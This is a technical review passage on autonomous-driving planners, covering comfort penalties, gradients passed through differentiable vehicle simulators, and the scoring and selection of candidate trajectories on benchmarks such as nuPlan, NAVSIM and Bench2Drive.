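Any positive weight makes the planner slower than the human. With $\lambda = 1$, it sets off at 1.86 m/s² and covers 14.8 metres. With $\lambda = 5$, it sets off at 1.44 m/s² and covers 11.5 metres. All of these accelerations are below the 2.40 m/s² bound, so the comfort score does not improve. If the reference distance is 16 metres, the lost progress lowers PDMS by 0.03 with $\lambda = 1$ and by 0.12 with $\lambda = 5$.

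A car that never moves has no acceleration or jerk, so it minimises the comfort penalty. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a similar bias in Bench2Drive's comfort score, which is the share of one-second segments that pass the test. Segments in which the car is stationary pass, but the coding errors make nearly all moving segments fail. Across eight planners, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD were stationary almost half the time and had the two highest comfort scores but the two lowest Driving Scores.

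Correcting the code reduced the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 equal lengths instead of one-second segments, so that planners got no credit for standing still, and the correlation fell to 0.06. With this version, planners that drove faster relative to the traffic tended to score lower on comfort. The correlation was −0.69, just short of significance at the 5 per cent level with eight planners.

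### Hinges, soft maxima and hard limits

A hinge at the bound removes the pull towards slow driving:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; |j_i| - 4.13\right)^2$$

The reinforcement-learning library ALF includes a penalty of this kind for a driving simulator. The penalty is zero when jerk is below 4 m/s³ or the car is nearly stationary. Otherwise, it grows with the square of the jerk above that threshold, up to a cap. The cap is suitable for a reward, but in a training loss it would produce zero gradient for the plans with the highest jerk.

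The hinge still averages over the plan. If the jerk exceeds the bound by 1 m/s³ at one step in 40, the loss is only 0.025, but the plan fails the test. The squared hinge also has zero slope at the bound, so if the imitation loss is lower for a sharper manoeuvre, the total loss is lowest slightly above the bound, where the plan fails. Starting the penalty below the bound, at 3.5 m/s³, would help, but it would also penalise some acceptable driving.

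A soft maximum comes closer to measuring the worst moment:

$$M_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta |j_i|}$$

As $\beta$ grows, $M_\beta$ approaches the largest jerk, but a small $\beta$ overestimates it. A plan with a jerk of 3 m/s³ at all 40 steps passes the test, yet its soft maximum is 6.7 m/s³ for $\beta = 1$. For $\beta = 10$ the value falls to 3.4 m/s³, but a step whose jerk is 0.5 m/s³ below the peak then has less than 1 per cent of the peak's influence on the gradient, so training smooths little more than one moment at a time and may create a new peak elsewhere.

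Designers could also put nuPlan's filter inside the loss. The filter is a fixed weighted sum, so gradients pass through it easily. The loss would then match the test more closely, but it would also miss the short jolts and rocking that the test misses.

Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comfort by Construction* that even under a well-shaped penalty, the best planner will still break the comfort bounds whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty. They instead restricted the actions available to planners trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, their method computes which accelerations and steering rates keep the car within its comfort limits, then spreads the planner's 91 possible actions over that range.

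| Comfort limits | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Aggressive human driving | 96.9% | 1.7% |
| Normal driving | 92.7% | 2.3% |

Without hard limits, the planners exceeded even the aggressive profile on more than a quarter of steps. The hard limits almost eliminated these violations but more than tripled collisions. Some abrupt manoeuvres had been preventing crashes, which supports the benchmarks' choice to give comfort a small weight rather than make it a gate.

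### The planned path and the car's motion

A training penalty usually applies to the planned positions, whereas the test applies to the car's motion after the tracking controller and vehicle model have acted. For positions $x_i$ along a straight road, spaced $\Delta t$ apart, a simple estimate of jerk is

$$j \approx \frac{x_{i+3} - 3x_{i+2} + 3x_{i+1} - x_i}{\Delta t^3}$$

If a plan has two positions per second, moving one of them by 10 centimetres changes the estimated jerk by up to 2.4 m/s³, and moving it by 17 centimetres by up to about 4.1 m/s³. A position error that hardly matters for safety can therefore dominate the comfort penalty.

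The controller may remove most of this jerk. Tracker code for the HUGSIM simulator, available on Hugging Face, fits a speed and acceleration profile to the planned positions with its own penalty on jerk. So the training loss can penalise kinks that the car would never follow. It can also miss jerk that comes from replanning, because a series of smooth plans can still produce a rough ride if they are inconsistent with one another.

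Training on the resulting motion avoids this mismatch. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the external controller with a learned one and passed gradients through a model of the vehicle. On Bench2Drive, this nearly halved mean jerk and reduced brake switching by 64 per cent compared with a widely used planner. The main objective compared only position, heading and speed with the expert's, so a smoother ride may not require a separate jerk penalty. But the experiment changed both the controller and the training, and either could account for part of the gain.

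### How well the bounds match passengers

nuPlan's bounds come from recordings of expert drivers, so they show how those drivers drove and not what their passengers found comfortable. They are also easy to satisfy. In NAVSIM's filtered training scenes, Dauner and colleagues report comfort scores of 99.9 for the human drivers and 100 for a planner that simply holds its speed and heading.

Research on passengers supports limits on acceleration and jerk, but not one set of limits for everyone. *A Nonlinear Constrained Optimization Framework for Comfortable and Customizable Motion Planning* (2013) reviews earlier studies in which discomfort increased with both quantities, and describes proposed jerk limits for road and rail vehicles. Temperature, seats and legroom, which planners don't control, also affect comfort. Rothenhäusler and colleagues take their limits from earlier work with three profiles.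 The strictest profile is based on public transport, where standing passengers can lose their balance. The normal profile is based on seated passengers, and the aggressive one on the extremes of human driving. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues cite perception research in which discomfort also depended on the direction of motion.

Averages also have some support as measures of comfort. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) follows the ISO 2631 standard, which uses a weighted root-mean-square acceleration. Such a measure would register the steady rocking that nuPlan's jerk filter mostly removes. A squared-acceleration loss may therefore sometimes be closer to what passengers feel, even though it predicts the benchmark's comfort score poorly. Different averages can also rank methods differently. The roundabout paper describes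 its own method as the most comfortable overall, although two alternatives had lower values on one of the paper's jerk measures.

The problem is harder in CARLA because, as Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) note in *CaRL*, no human reference values exist for its vehicle physics. They describe comfort as a subjective human feeling. For their reinforcement-learning planner, also called CaRL, they chose wide bounds that it could meet, and they warn that the resulting motion might be uncomfortable in a real car. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues later found that CaRL had the highest comfort of the eight planners they compared, after adjusting for speed. They describe its reward as having no comfort term, but the CaRL paper lists comfort among its penalties, so the result is not evidence that smooth driving emerges without a comfort penalty.

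## Passing gradients through a driving simulator

The imitation loss in *CarPlanner* could correct a pose that was off the road, but not the speed at which the car had entered a bend two seconds earlier. With a differentiable vehicle model, training can correct the earlier speed too. The planner drives in simulation, a loss measures how far its motion is from a target, and the training software traces that loss back through every simulated step to the planner's weights. Researchers call this backpropagation through time, or analytic policy gradients.

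Let $s_t$ be the state of the car and its surroundings at step $t$, $a_t$ the planner's action and $w$ its weights. The planner $\pi_w$ and the simulator $f$ take turns:

$$a_t = \pi_w(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

If $\ell_t$ is the cost of the state at step $t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\ell_t}{dw} = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial s_t}\left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{t} \frac{ds_i}{ds_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_{k-1}}\,\frac{\partial a_{k-1}}{\partial w}$$

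The sum has one term for each earlier action. From right to left, the factors are the effect of the weights on that action, the effect of the action on the next state, the way this change carries forward from step to step, and its effect on the cost. Each factor in the product includes the planner's own reaction to the changed state:

$$\frac{ds_i}{ds_{i-1}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi_w}{\partial s}$$

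For example, suppose a car brakes on a straight road, the simulator moves it in steps of a tenth of a second, and the planner's later actions stay the same. Braking 1 m/s² harder in the first step leaves the car 19 centimetres further back after two seconds. The same extra braking in the nineteenth step leaves it only 1 centimetre further back. If the car ends up too close to a stationary lorry, the gradient is therefore much larger for the early braking than for the late braking.

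The method also reduces covariate shift, because the planner trains on states its own driving produced. If it drifts towards the kerb in simulation, the loss measures how far it has drifted and the gradient corrects the actions that caused the drift. DAgger needs an expert to label such states, whereas this method uses the recorded human path as the target, which is reasonable as long as the car stays close to that path.

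### Urban Driver

*Urban Driver* applied this method in 2021 to 100 hours of recorded driving in Palo Alto. Its simulator stores the positions of lanes, traffic lights and other road users relative to the car. Other road users follow their recorded motion. If the planner's car is 30 centimetres to the left of the recorded one, the simulator shifts everything else 30 centimetres to the right in the car's view, a change of coordinates that has a simple derivative.

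The vehicle model adds each action directly to the car's position and heading, so the car can slide sideways. In training, the planner drives for 32 steps. The first 20 only move it away from the human's starting state, and the loss covers the last 12.

The first experiment used only an L1 loss on position and heading. In the results below, a safety failure is a collision or a sideways deviation of more than 2 metres from the human path.

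| Training | Safety failures per 1,000 miles | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 3,091 | 1.57 m |
| Imitation with altered recordings | 567 | 0.74 m |
| Simulated driving, gradient cut between steps | 341 | 0.46 m |
| Simulated driving, full gradient | 260 | 0.42 m |

The last two planners both trained on their own simulated driving, so comparing them shows the effect of the longer gradient, which reduced failures by about a quarter. Most of the improvement over plain imitation came from altered recordings or from practice in simulation, without the longer gradient.

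A second set of experiments added penalties for acceleration and collisions:

$$L = \|\bar p_t - p_t\|_1 + \alpha\,|\text{acc}(a_t)| + \beta\sum_i \text{coll}_i(p_t)$$

Here $\bar p_t$ and $p_t$ are the human's and the planner's poses, and $\text{coll}_i$ is the overlap of covering circles with vehicle $i$. These runs discarded only the first 5 steps of each simulated drive, which raised failure rates. The next table shows the effect of the acceleration weight $\alpha$, with $\beta = 0$. Each cell gives safety failures, then comfort failures (acceleration above 3 m/s²), per 1,000 miles.

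| $\alpha$ | Altered recordings | Gradient cut | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,553 / 23,526 | 1,428 / 20,980 | 2,512 / 10,168 |
| 0.03 | 11,026 / 9,815 | 2,205 / 15,546 | 2,147 / 4,670 |
| 0.1 | 11,068 / 7,679 | 2,316 / 28,780 | 2,737 / 3,307 |

With the full gradient, a tenfold increase in the penalty weight reduced comfort failures by two-thirds, while safety failures rose by 9 per cent. Jerk failures fell by 79 per cent, although the loss had no jerk term. With the gradient cut between steps, the heaviest penalty produced the most comfort failures. Smooth driving depends on how actions change from one step to the next, so a gradient that covers several steps should help.

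The full gradient had no such advantage with the collision penalty. This table gives collisions per 1,000 miles, with $\alpha = 0$:

| $\beta$ | Altered recordings | Gradient cut | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 772 | 1,654 | 2,055 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 612 | 765 |
| 10,000 | 568 | 380 | 669 |

The penalty reduced collisions for all three planners, but the full-gradient planner had the most collisions at every collision weight. *Urban Driver* suggests that without an acceleration penalty, a planner can correct its position in a single step and has less need to plan ahead. The vehicle model makes this easy because it lets the car jump sideways, so the car doesn't have to brake early. The full-gradient planner's comfort failures also rose from 205,131 to 508,679 as the collision weight increased.

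### Controllers trained in Waymax

*Waymax* (2023) describes a larger simulator that can run entirely inside software that computes derivatives automatically. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool, 2024) uses this simulator and nearly 500,000 recorded nine-second scenarios to train planners that output steering and acceleration.

They found that many of the derivatives in Waymax were useless for training. The true-or-false collision and off-road checks have no usable derivative. The car's motion does not depend on the map or the traffic lights, so its derivatives with respect to them are zero. They therefore trained on the distance to the recorded human states, and adjusted the bicycle model so that its derivatives behaved well when headings wrap from 360 degrees to 0.

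In replayed traffic, with the bicycle model, a planner trained to copy human actions collided in 24.8 per cent of scenarios and left the road in 26.7 per cent. For a planner trained with gradients passed through the vehicle model, the rates were 8.0 and 2.8 per cent. These figures come from the best of 32 simulated drives per scenario. The imitation planner nevertheless had the lower displacement error, at 1.42 metres compared with 2.01.

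The choice of target mattered even more than the gradient did. When the loss compared only positions, the planner collided in 56.7 per cent of scenarios. Adding speed and heading to the loss reduced the collision rate to 8.8 per cent, while displacement error stayed near 2.1 metres. Those runs used a vehicle model that can change heading independently of position, so many of the collisions may have happened because cars in the correct position had the wrong heading.

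In *Dream to Drive*, Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues (2025) also used the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one. This let them train networks to predict states and plan ahead, as well as choose actions.

### A controller inside the training loop

DIVA, the 2026 planner in *Beyond Planning*, uses a far more detailed vehicle model. Wang and colleagues measured how the CARLA car responds to throttle, brake and steering, including its gear changes and delays. During training, a learned controller turns the plan into commands, and the model simulates two seconds of driving in 40 steps. The loss compares the simulated motion with the expert's.

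A stationary car stays still under slightly more or less braking, and a very light touch on the throttle has no effect, so the correct derivative in both cases is zero. Learning would therefore get no signal just where the car has to set off or stop. Wang and colleagues keep the realistic response in the simulation but replace the zero slope with 0.1 when computing the gradient for the throttle-brake split and the lower limit on speed. The gradient is no longer exact, but it still gives a direction for learning.

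The vehicle model also has to be accurate for the kind of driving the controller does. The first trained controller used smooth, moderate throttle, which the original measurements barely covered, and the model overestimated the vehicle's speed. Wang and colleagues corrected the model with data from that controller and trained again.

They also changed the loss for situations where a car might either stop or go. Suppose similar recordings end with the expert stopping with probability $p$ and continuing otherwise, and the two outcomes lie a distance $D$ apart. An ordinary absolute-error loss favours stopping only when $p$ exceeds one half, which makes the planner brake late. DIVA counts an error four times as heavily if the car is ahead of the expert or faster. Going then has an expected cost of $4pD$, and stopping costs $(1-p)D$, so stopping is better when

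$$4p > 1-p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > 0.2$$

The heavier weight applies only in situations labeled as braking in the training data. Using it is a choice about risk, since the planner will sometimes stop when the expert would have gone.

On Bench2Drive, DIVA had a Driving Score of 86.7, compared with 83.3 for TF++, a widely used planner with a conventional controller. Wang and colleagues then retrained DIVA with one change at a time and tested each version on 52 difficult routes:

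| Change to DIVA | Driving Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert's commands, without a vehicle model | −7.4 | −14.3 to −0.5 |
| Use a simple bicycle model | −0.8 | −8.1 to +6.6 |
| Treat stopping and going errors equally | −4.3 | −12.4 to +3.9 |
| Pass no control gradient to the planner | −3.8 | −11.3 to +3.7 |
| Pass the full control gradient to the planner | −8.7 | −15.9 to −2.0 |

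The evidence supports training the controller through a vehicle model, although removing the model also removed other parts of the training that depended on it. A detailed model mainly made the ride smoother. The benefit of the stop-or-go loss is uncertain because its interval includes zero.

The last two rows concern the planner, to which DIVA passes back a tenth of the control gradient. Passing back none of it had no clear effect, and passing back all of it distorted the planned routes. So this experiment does not show that a planner drives better when it receives gradients from the vehicle's motion.

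DIVA also gets no new camera images during its two simulated seconds. A camera-based planner driving through a long simulation would need a new image at each step, and a complete gradient would have to pass through the program that draws it. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues considered that this required too much computation in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026). Their video generator takes 1.4 GPU-hours per scene, and searching for one dangerous manoeuvre by another car takes about 60 attempts. They instead copied the planning part of each network and connected it directly to the positions of surrounding vehicles. Gradients through this copy, a bicycle model and a smooth distance objective helped them find 50 dangerous scenes per planner. Training on videos of those scenes cut one planner's collision rate from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent and another's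 from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent.

### Long chains can explode

The product in the chain rule has one factor for each step between an action and its consequence. Over 150 steps, the product is about 1,500 if every factor is 1.05, and a small error in an early derivative can dominate the gradient. If every factor is 0.95, the product is about 0.0005 and the early action gets almost no correction.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem on a simulated four-legged robot. When gradients were traced through all 400 steps of a run, the robot did not learn to walk under any of the settings tested. The average loss over many random runs changed smoothly with the weights, but the variance of the gradients grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging over more runs reduces the variance too slowly to offset that growth.

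A legged robot's motion is very sensitive to small changes because its feet repeatedly strike the ground. Waymax does not simulate the physics of impact, and a bicycle model is much less sensitive, so gradients probably explode less readily in driving. But the feedback between planner and car that enlarges driving errors can also enlarge gradients.

One remedy is to limit how far back the gradient passes through the simulator. Metz and colleagues got the robot to walk this way, but only for a narrow range of cutoff lengths. Nachkov and colleagues cut the gradient between successive simulator states, so it reaches earlier steps only through the network's memory. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) divides each run into segments, adds an estimate of the reward after each segment, and limits the size of the gradient. Limiting the size alone did not work for Metz and colleagues. According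 to *PIPPS* (2019), it may fail because, although it prevents huge steps, it cannot restore a useful direction once the gradient has become random.

A gentler option is to weaken the gradient at each step, as *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) does for drones. *Urban Driver* discounts later costs by 20 per cent per step, so a cost eleven steps away counts 9 per cent as much as an immediate one. Passing gradients through many steps is attractive because it credits early actions for their later effects, and all of these methods lose some of that credit.

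### The slope that sampling misses

Even a short, stable chain cannot provide a gradient for a yes-or-no collision test. Suppose a planner passes a parked van many times, and small random variations make its clearance $c$ normally distributed with mean $\mu = 0.2$ metres and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ metres. The car hits the van when $c < 0$, so the collision probability is

$$P(\mu) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi(-2) \approx 0.023$$

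where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With $\varphi$ for its density, the slope is

$$\frac{dP}{d\mu} = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) = -\frac{0.054}{0.1} \approx -0.54 \text{ per metre}$$

An extra centimetre of average clearance would prevent about one collision per 200 passes, so the collision probability is smooth and has a useful slope.

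A differentiable simulator does not compute this slope. It takes the derivative of each sampled pass and averages the results. In one pass the clearance is 23 centimetres and the outcome is 0. In another it is −2 centimetres and the outcome is 1. A tiny increase in $\mu$ changes neither outcome, so both derivatives are zero, and the average over a million passes is also zero. With $h(c)$ equal to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise,

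$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[h(c)] = -0.54, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{dh(c)}{d\mu}\right] = 0$$

The true slope comes from passes at the edge of contact, where a tiny shift turns a collision into a miss. The density of clearances there is 0.54 per metre, but the chance that a sample lands exactly on the edge is zero. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) make the same point with a step function in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* They also note that the sampled derivatives agree perfectly, so their variance is zero and doesn't reveal the error. Reinforcement learning can recover the missing slope by comparing the outcomes of different samples.

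Another option is to soften contact, so that the penalty falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a narrow band centred on contact. If the band is 1 centimetre wide, the average slope is still about −0.54, but only 0.54 per cent of passes fall inside the band, each with a slope of −100. In a batch of 100 passes, there is a 58 per cent chance that none falls inside, in which case the estimated slope is zero. If exactly one does, the estimate is −1, almost twice the correct size. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, because a typical finite batch gives a misleading estimate even though the average over infinitely many would be right.

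A band 20 centimetres wide contains 16 per cent of the passes, so the estimate is much steadier. But the average slope is −0.79 instead of −0.54, because the penalty now also applies to safe passes with less than 10 centimetres of clearance. Softening the penalty restores a slope but changes the problem, so the best plan can change too.

Suh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a task where one block pushes another. Direct gradients worked better than comparing sampled outcomes when the contact was modeled as a soft spring, but worse when the spring was stiff. They proposed mixing the two estimates and relying less on direct gradients where the two disagree. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the bias in tasks designed to show it. But on standard robot tasks, noise was the larger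 problem, and weighting the two estimates by their variance at each step was enough.

That reassuring result may not carry over to driving scores. In the robot tasks, contact produces forces that change the motion, so even a noisy derivative contains some information. In Waymax, a collision changes only a true-or-false value. That value's sampled derivatives are exactly zero, so a method that selects the lower-variance estimate would choose the wrong one.

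### Traffic that does not react

Under log replay, the derivative of another car's position with respect to the planner's action is also zero, so if the planner merges in front of a lorry, the gradient of a collision penalty does not account for the room a real driver would probably make. Rear collisions made up 101 of *Urban Driver*'s 260 safety failures per 1,000 miles, and the paper attributes some of them to replayed traffic.

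Nachkov and colleagues also tested their Waymax planners among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The collision rate of the planner trained through the simulator rose from 8.0 to 27.1 per cent, about the same as the 26.5 per cent for plain imitation. It still left the road much less often than the imitation planner, in 5.6 per cent of scenarios against 21.3. Perhaps it had learned to infer what the human driver did from the behaviour of replayed cars, such as slowing to leave a gap.

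*Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* avoids replay during planning by using a learned policy to move all the cars in each simulated future. The paper's classifier then rates the result. With one simulated future of two seconds, gradients reduced the collision rate only from 13.8 to 13.5 per cent. With four futures of one second each, the rate was 6.2 per cent without gradients and 5.1 per cent with them. Most of the gain came from comparing several futures, which requires no gradient.

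## Scoring candidate trajectories and choosing among them

A planner can avoid differentiating a driving score by producing several trajectories, scoring each one and following the one that scores highest. Comparing scores requires no derivatives, so the score need not be smooth. The hard parts are producing good candidates and scoring them correctly before the car has moved.

### PDM-Closed

Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Closed this way for nuPlan. The planner first searches the map for a short sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line. It predicts other road users' motion by assuming each keeps its current speed and direction, and it treats an intersection with a red light as a stationary obstacle.

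Each of the 15 candidates follows the centre line, or a line one metre to either side of it, with a target speed of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the speed limit. The Intelligent Driver Model sets the acceleration along each of them:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left(1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{10}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle in front and $s^*$ the desired gap. The maximum acceleration $a$ is 1.5 m/s². When a car follows another and both travel at 10 m/s, $s^*$ is 16 metres, which is 1 metre plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds.

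PDM-Closed simulates each candidate for four seconds using a copy of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model, then scores the resulting motion. According to Dauner and colleagues, the score is nearly nuPlan's own, but it omits the speed-limit term because the candidates already keep to the limit. It also omits the gate for making progress, because the distance a human would have driven is not available to a planner on the road. The planner drives the highest-scoring candidate, but brakes as hard as it can if that candidate would collide within two seconds.

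PDM-Closed scores 93 in replayed traffic, while the plain IDM planner scores 76, but some of that lead may come from other changes, such as its harder acceleration. PDM-Closed takes 91 milliseconds to produce a plan, compared with 27 for the IDM planner.

PDM-Closed needs accurate positions for everything around the car, and nuPlan supplies them. A real car has to estimate them from its sensors, and a rule applied to a wrong position gives a wrong score. In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much rules help when the positions are estimates. Their baseline planner, which chooses among 4,096 fixed trajectories by their resemblance to human driving, had a PDMS of 79.7. Applying rules to positions detected by a network raised the score only to 79.9. Training the planner to predict the rules' scores directly from sensor data instead raised it to 82.6.

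### Predicting the score from sensor data

Most later planners of this kind follow the pattern of Hydra-MDP, which won the NAVSIM challenge in 2024. Li and colleagues sampled 700,000 four-second trajectories from nuPlan's recordings, grouped similar ones, and kept the centre of each group. This left a set of 4,096 or 8,192 trajectories, and the planner chooses from that same set in every scene.

Before training, they ran every trajectory in the set through the simulator in every training scene and stored the sub-scores. With five sub-scores for each of the 8,192 trajectories, each scene has 40,960 labels. The simulator uses the actual movements of every road user during the four seconds, which the planner has to infer.

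A network then learns to predict these labels from camera images and lidar. Let $\hat s_i^m$ be the stored value of sub-score $m$ for trajectory $i$, and $s_i^m$ the network's prediction. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i \;-\; \sum_{m,i}\Big[\hat s_i^m \log s_i^m + (1-\hat s_i^m)\log(1-s_i^m)\Big]$$

The first sum is an imitation term. The network gives each trajectory a probability $p_i$ of being the human driver's choice, and the target $y_i$ is larger for trajectories closer to the human path:

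$$y_i = \frac{e^{-d_i^2}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j^2}}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between trajectory $i$ and the human path.

The second sum trains the network on the driving score. Suppose a trajectory hits a parked van, so its collision label is 0, but the network predicts 0.7. The loss for this label is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20. If the network computes its prediction as $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the slope is

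$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = s - \hat s = 0.7$$

Gradient descent therefore lowers $z$, which lowers the predicted chance of a safe pass. The trajectory does not change. No gradient passes through the controller, the vehicle model or the fault rules, because the simulator has already applied them and stored the result as a number. Training needs only the gradient of the prediction error, which is nonzero even in scenes where the gradient of PDMS is zero because the car crashes.

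When the car drives, the network predicts the sub-scores of every trajectory in the set, and the planner picks the one with the lowest cost:

$$f_i = -\Big(w_1\log p_i + w_2\log s_i^{\text{NC}} + w_3\log s_i^{\text{DAC}} + w_4\log\big(5s_i^{\text{TTC}}+2s_i^{\text{C}}+5s_i^{\text{EP}}\big)\Big)$$

With $w_1 = 0$ and the other weights equal to 1, the trajectory with the highest predicted PDMS has the lowest cost. Li and colleagues searched a grid of weights instead. The best values were usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for imitation, 0.1 and 1 for each gate, and 1 and 10 for the averaged terms. The tuning raised PDMS from 83.0 to 85.7, mostly by keeping the car on the road, which raised the drivable-area score from 91.7 to 96.1. Li and colleagues conclude that the predicted rule scores should count for more than resemblance to the human driver.

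Training the network on the total score alone gave a result of 80.2, compared with 83.0 for training on separate sub-scores and 80.9 for a planner that used the same set of trajectories and learned only by imitation. Li and colleagues attribute the total-score version's result to the irregular distribution of the total. A total of zero can also mean either a collision or a road departure, and separate labels distinguish the two.

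Hydra-MDP scored 86.5 with a small image network, and 91.0 when Li and colleagues combined three larger models. PDM-Closed scored 89.1 on the same scenes, below the combined models even though it had exact positions. It evaluates far fewer candidates and uses constant-speed forecasts to do so, whereas Hydra-MDP learned from what other road users did. The NAVSIM version of PDM-Closed also brakes inconsistently, which may lower its score.

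### From Hydra-MDP to current planners

*Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) dropped the lidar and added labels for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. With a larger image network, a single model matched the earlier combination's 91.0. The new labels raised the driving-direction score from 97.8 to 99.1 and lane keeping from 67.6 to 70.1, but drivable-area compliance fell from 98.6 to 97.8 and progress from 85.7 to 84.0. Extended comfort compares two successive plans, so a table of labels for single trajectories cannot include it. In a smaller version of the model, extended comfort improved from 92.3 to 97.7 when the network combined past and current images.

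Later planners changed the candidates as well as the labels. The table's scores for five planners come from *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026), and its PDMS for SparseDriveV2 comes from *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The last column is the two-stage EPDMS on NAVSIM v2's difficult scenes. Hydra-MDP's figures are for a later, stronger version than the one that scored 86.5.

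| Planner | Candidates | PDMS | Two-stage EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, with exact positions | 15 from rules | 89.1 | 56.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | fixed set | 90.9 | 40.9 |
| GTRS-A | fixed set | 90.4 | 45.4 |
| ZTRS | fixed set | 86.9 | 48.1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | denser fixed set | 92.0 | – |
| DrivoR | new ones for each scene | 94.6 | 54.6 |

GTRS trains its scorer to transfer between sets of trajectories. It did slightly worse than Hydra-MDP on the ordinary scenes but better on the difficult ones.

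ZTRS drops the imitation term and learns only from the scores. Of the learned planners compared, it had the highest drivable-area score (99.5) but the lowest progress score (74.7). Without human recordings to copy, it may have learned to drive too cautiously. It beat both Hydra-MDP and GTRS-A on the difficult scenes, so a planner can be competitive without imitation. The planners differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping imitation.

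SparseDriveV2 keeps a fixed set of candidate trajectories but makes it denser. In the closed-loop Bench2Drive results that Wang and colleagues collected, its Driving Score was 89.15, compared with 83.02 for DriveSuprim, which also selects from a dense set, and 59.95 for Hydra-MDP.

DrivoR generates candidates for each scene and trains a separate scorer to rate them. The candidates change as the generator learns, so a single table of labels computed in advance can't cover them. But the scorer learns to rate trajectories that are not on any fixed list, which matters when a planner searches for better ones.

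### Searching for better candidates while driving

If every candidate is poor, even a perfect scorer can only pick the least bad one. A planner can instead use the scores to decide which trajectories to try next. Diffusion-ES (2024) does this with a diffusion model. It keeps the highest-scoring trajectories, adds noise to them, denoises them with the model and scores the new versions. The score can be any function the planner can evaluate.

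TOAD, the method of Xu and colleagues, searches around an existing planner's output without retraining the planner. It describes each trajectory with 16 numbers, the acceleration and turning rate at eight steps. The search starts from the planner's own choice and draws 64 random variations, with a spread that depends on how much the planner's candidates differ. DrivoR's scorer rates each variation, and TOAD uses the average and spread of the best eight to draw the next 64. This is called the cross-entropy method, and five rounds are usually enough.

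TOAD maximises

$$J(u) = S(u) - 0.5\,\lVert u - u_{\text{base}}\rVert^2 - 0.05\,C_{\text{comfort}}(u)$$

where $u$ is the list of controls, $S$ the predicted score and $u_{\text{base}}$ the original plan. The second term keeps the search close to the original plan, and $C_{\text{comfort}}$ adds up squared violations of the comfort bounds. Finally, TOAD compares the result with the original plan and returns whichever has the higher predicted score after the comfort penalty.

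| Planner | EPDMS before | Candidates re-ranked by DrivoR's scorer | With TOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 34.7 | 45.6 | 49.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 40.9 | 37.3 | 49.7 |
| DrivoR | 54.6 | – | 56.3 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to the search, which finds trajectories that were not among the original candidates. This explanation fits Hydra-MDP, where re-ranking alone made results worse. But for iPad, about 11 of the 15 points gained came from better ranking.

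DrivoR's scorer is a neural network, so Xu and colleagues tried improving trajectories by following its gradient. Ten gradient steps raised DrivoR's score by 0.5 points and took 100 milliseconds, while the cross-entropy search raised it by 1.7 points in 2 milliseconds. They found that the gradient method got stuck at trajectories that were better than their close neighbours but not the best available. A smooth approximation to the score therefore does not guarantee that gradients are the best way to optimise it.

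TOAD also helped DrivoR in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator. The driving score rose in three of four groups of scenes, with the largest gain from 39.7 to 49.9, and fell in the fourth from 44.2 to 42.8. The car completed less of its route in three of the four groups, so part of the gain came from more cautious driving.

DriveTTO searches for better endpoints in shrinking areas around the planner's candidates, refines the path, and makes most later changes only if two separately trained scorers both predict a gain. Rao and colleagues report a PDMS of 95.5, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers, and a two-stage EPDMS of 57.1. They chose the settings using the test scenes, so the gains may be smaller on other scenes. Processing the images and searching took a median of 1.31 seconds, far too long for a planner that has to replan ten times a second.

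### Exact tests on smooth candidates

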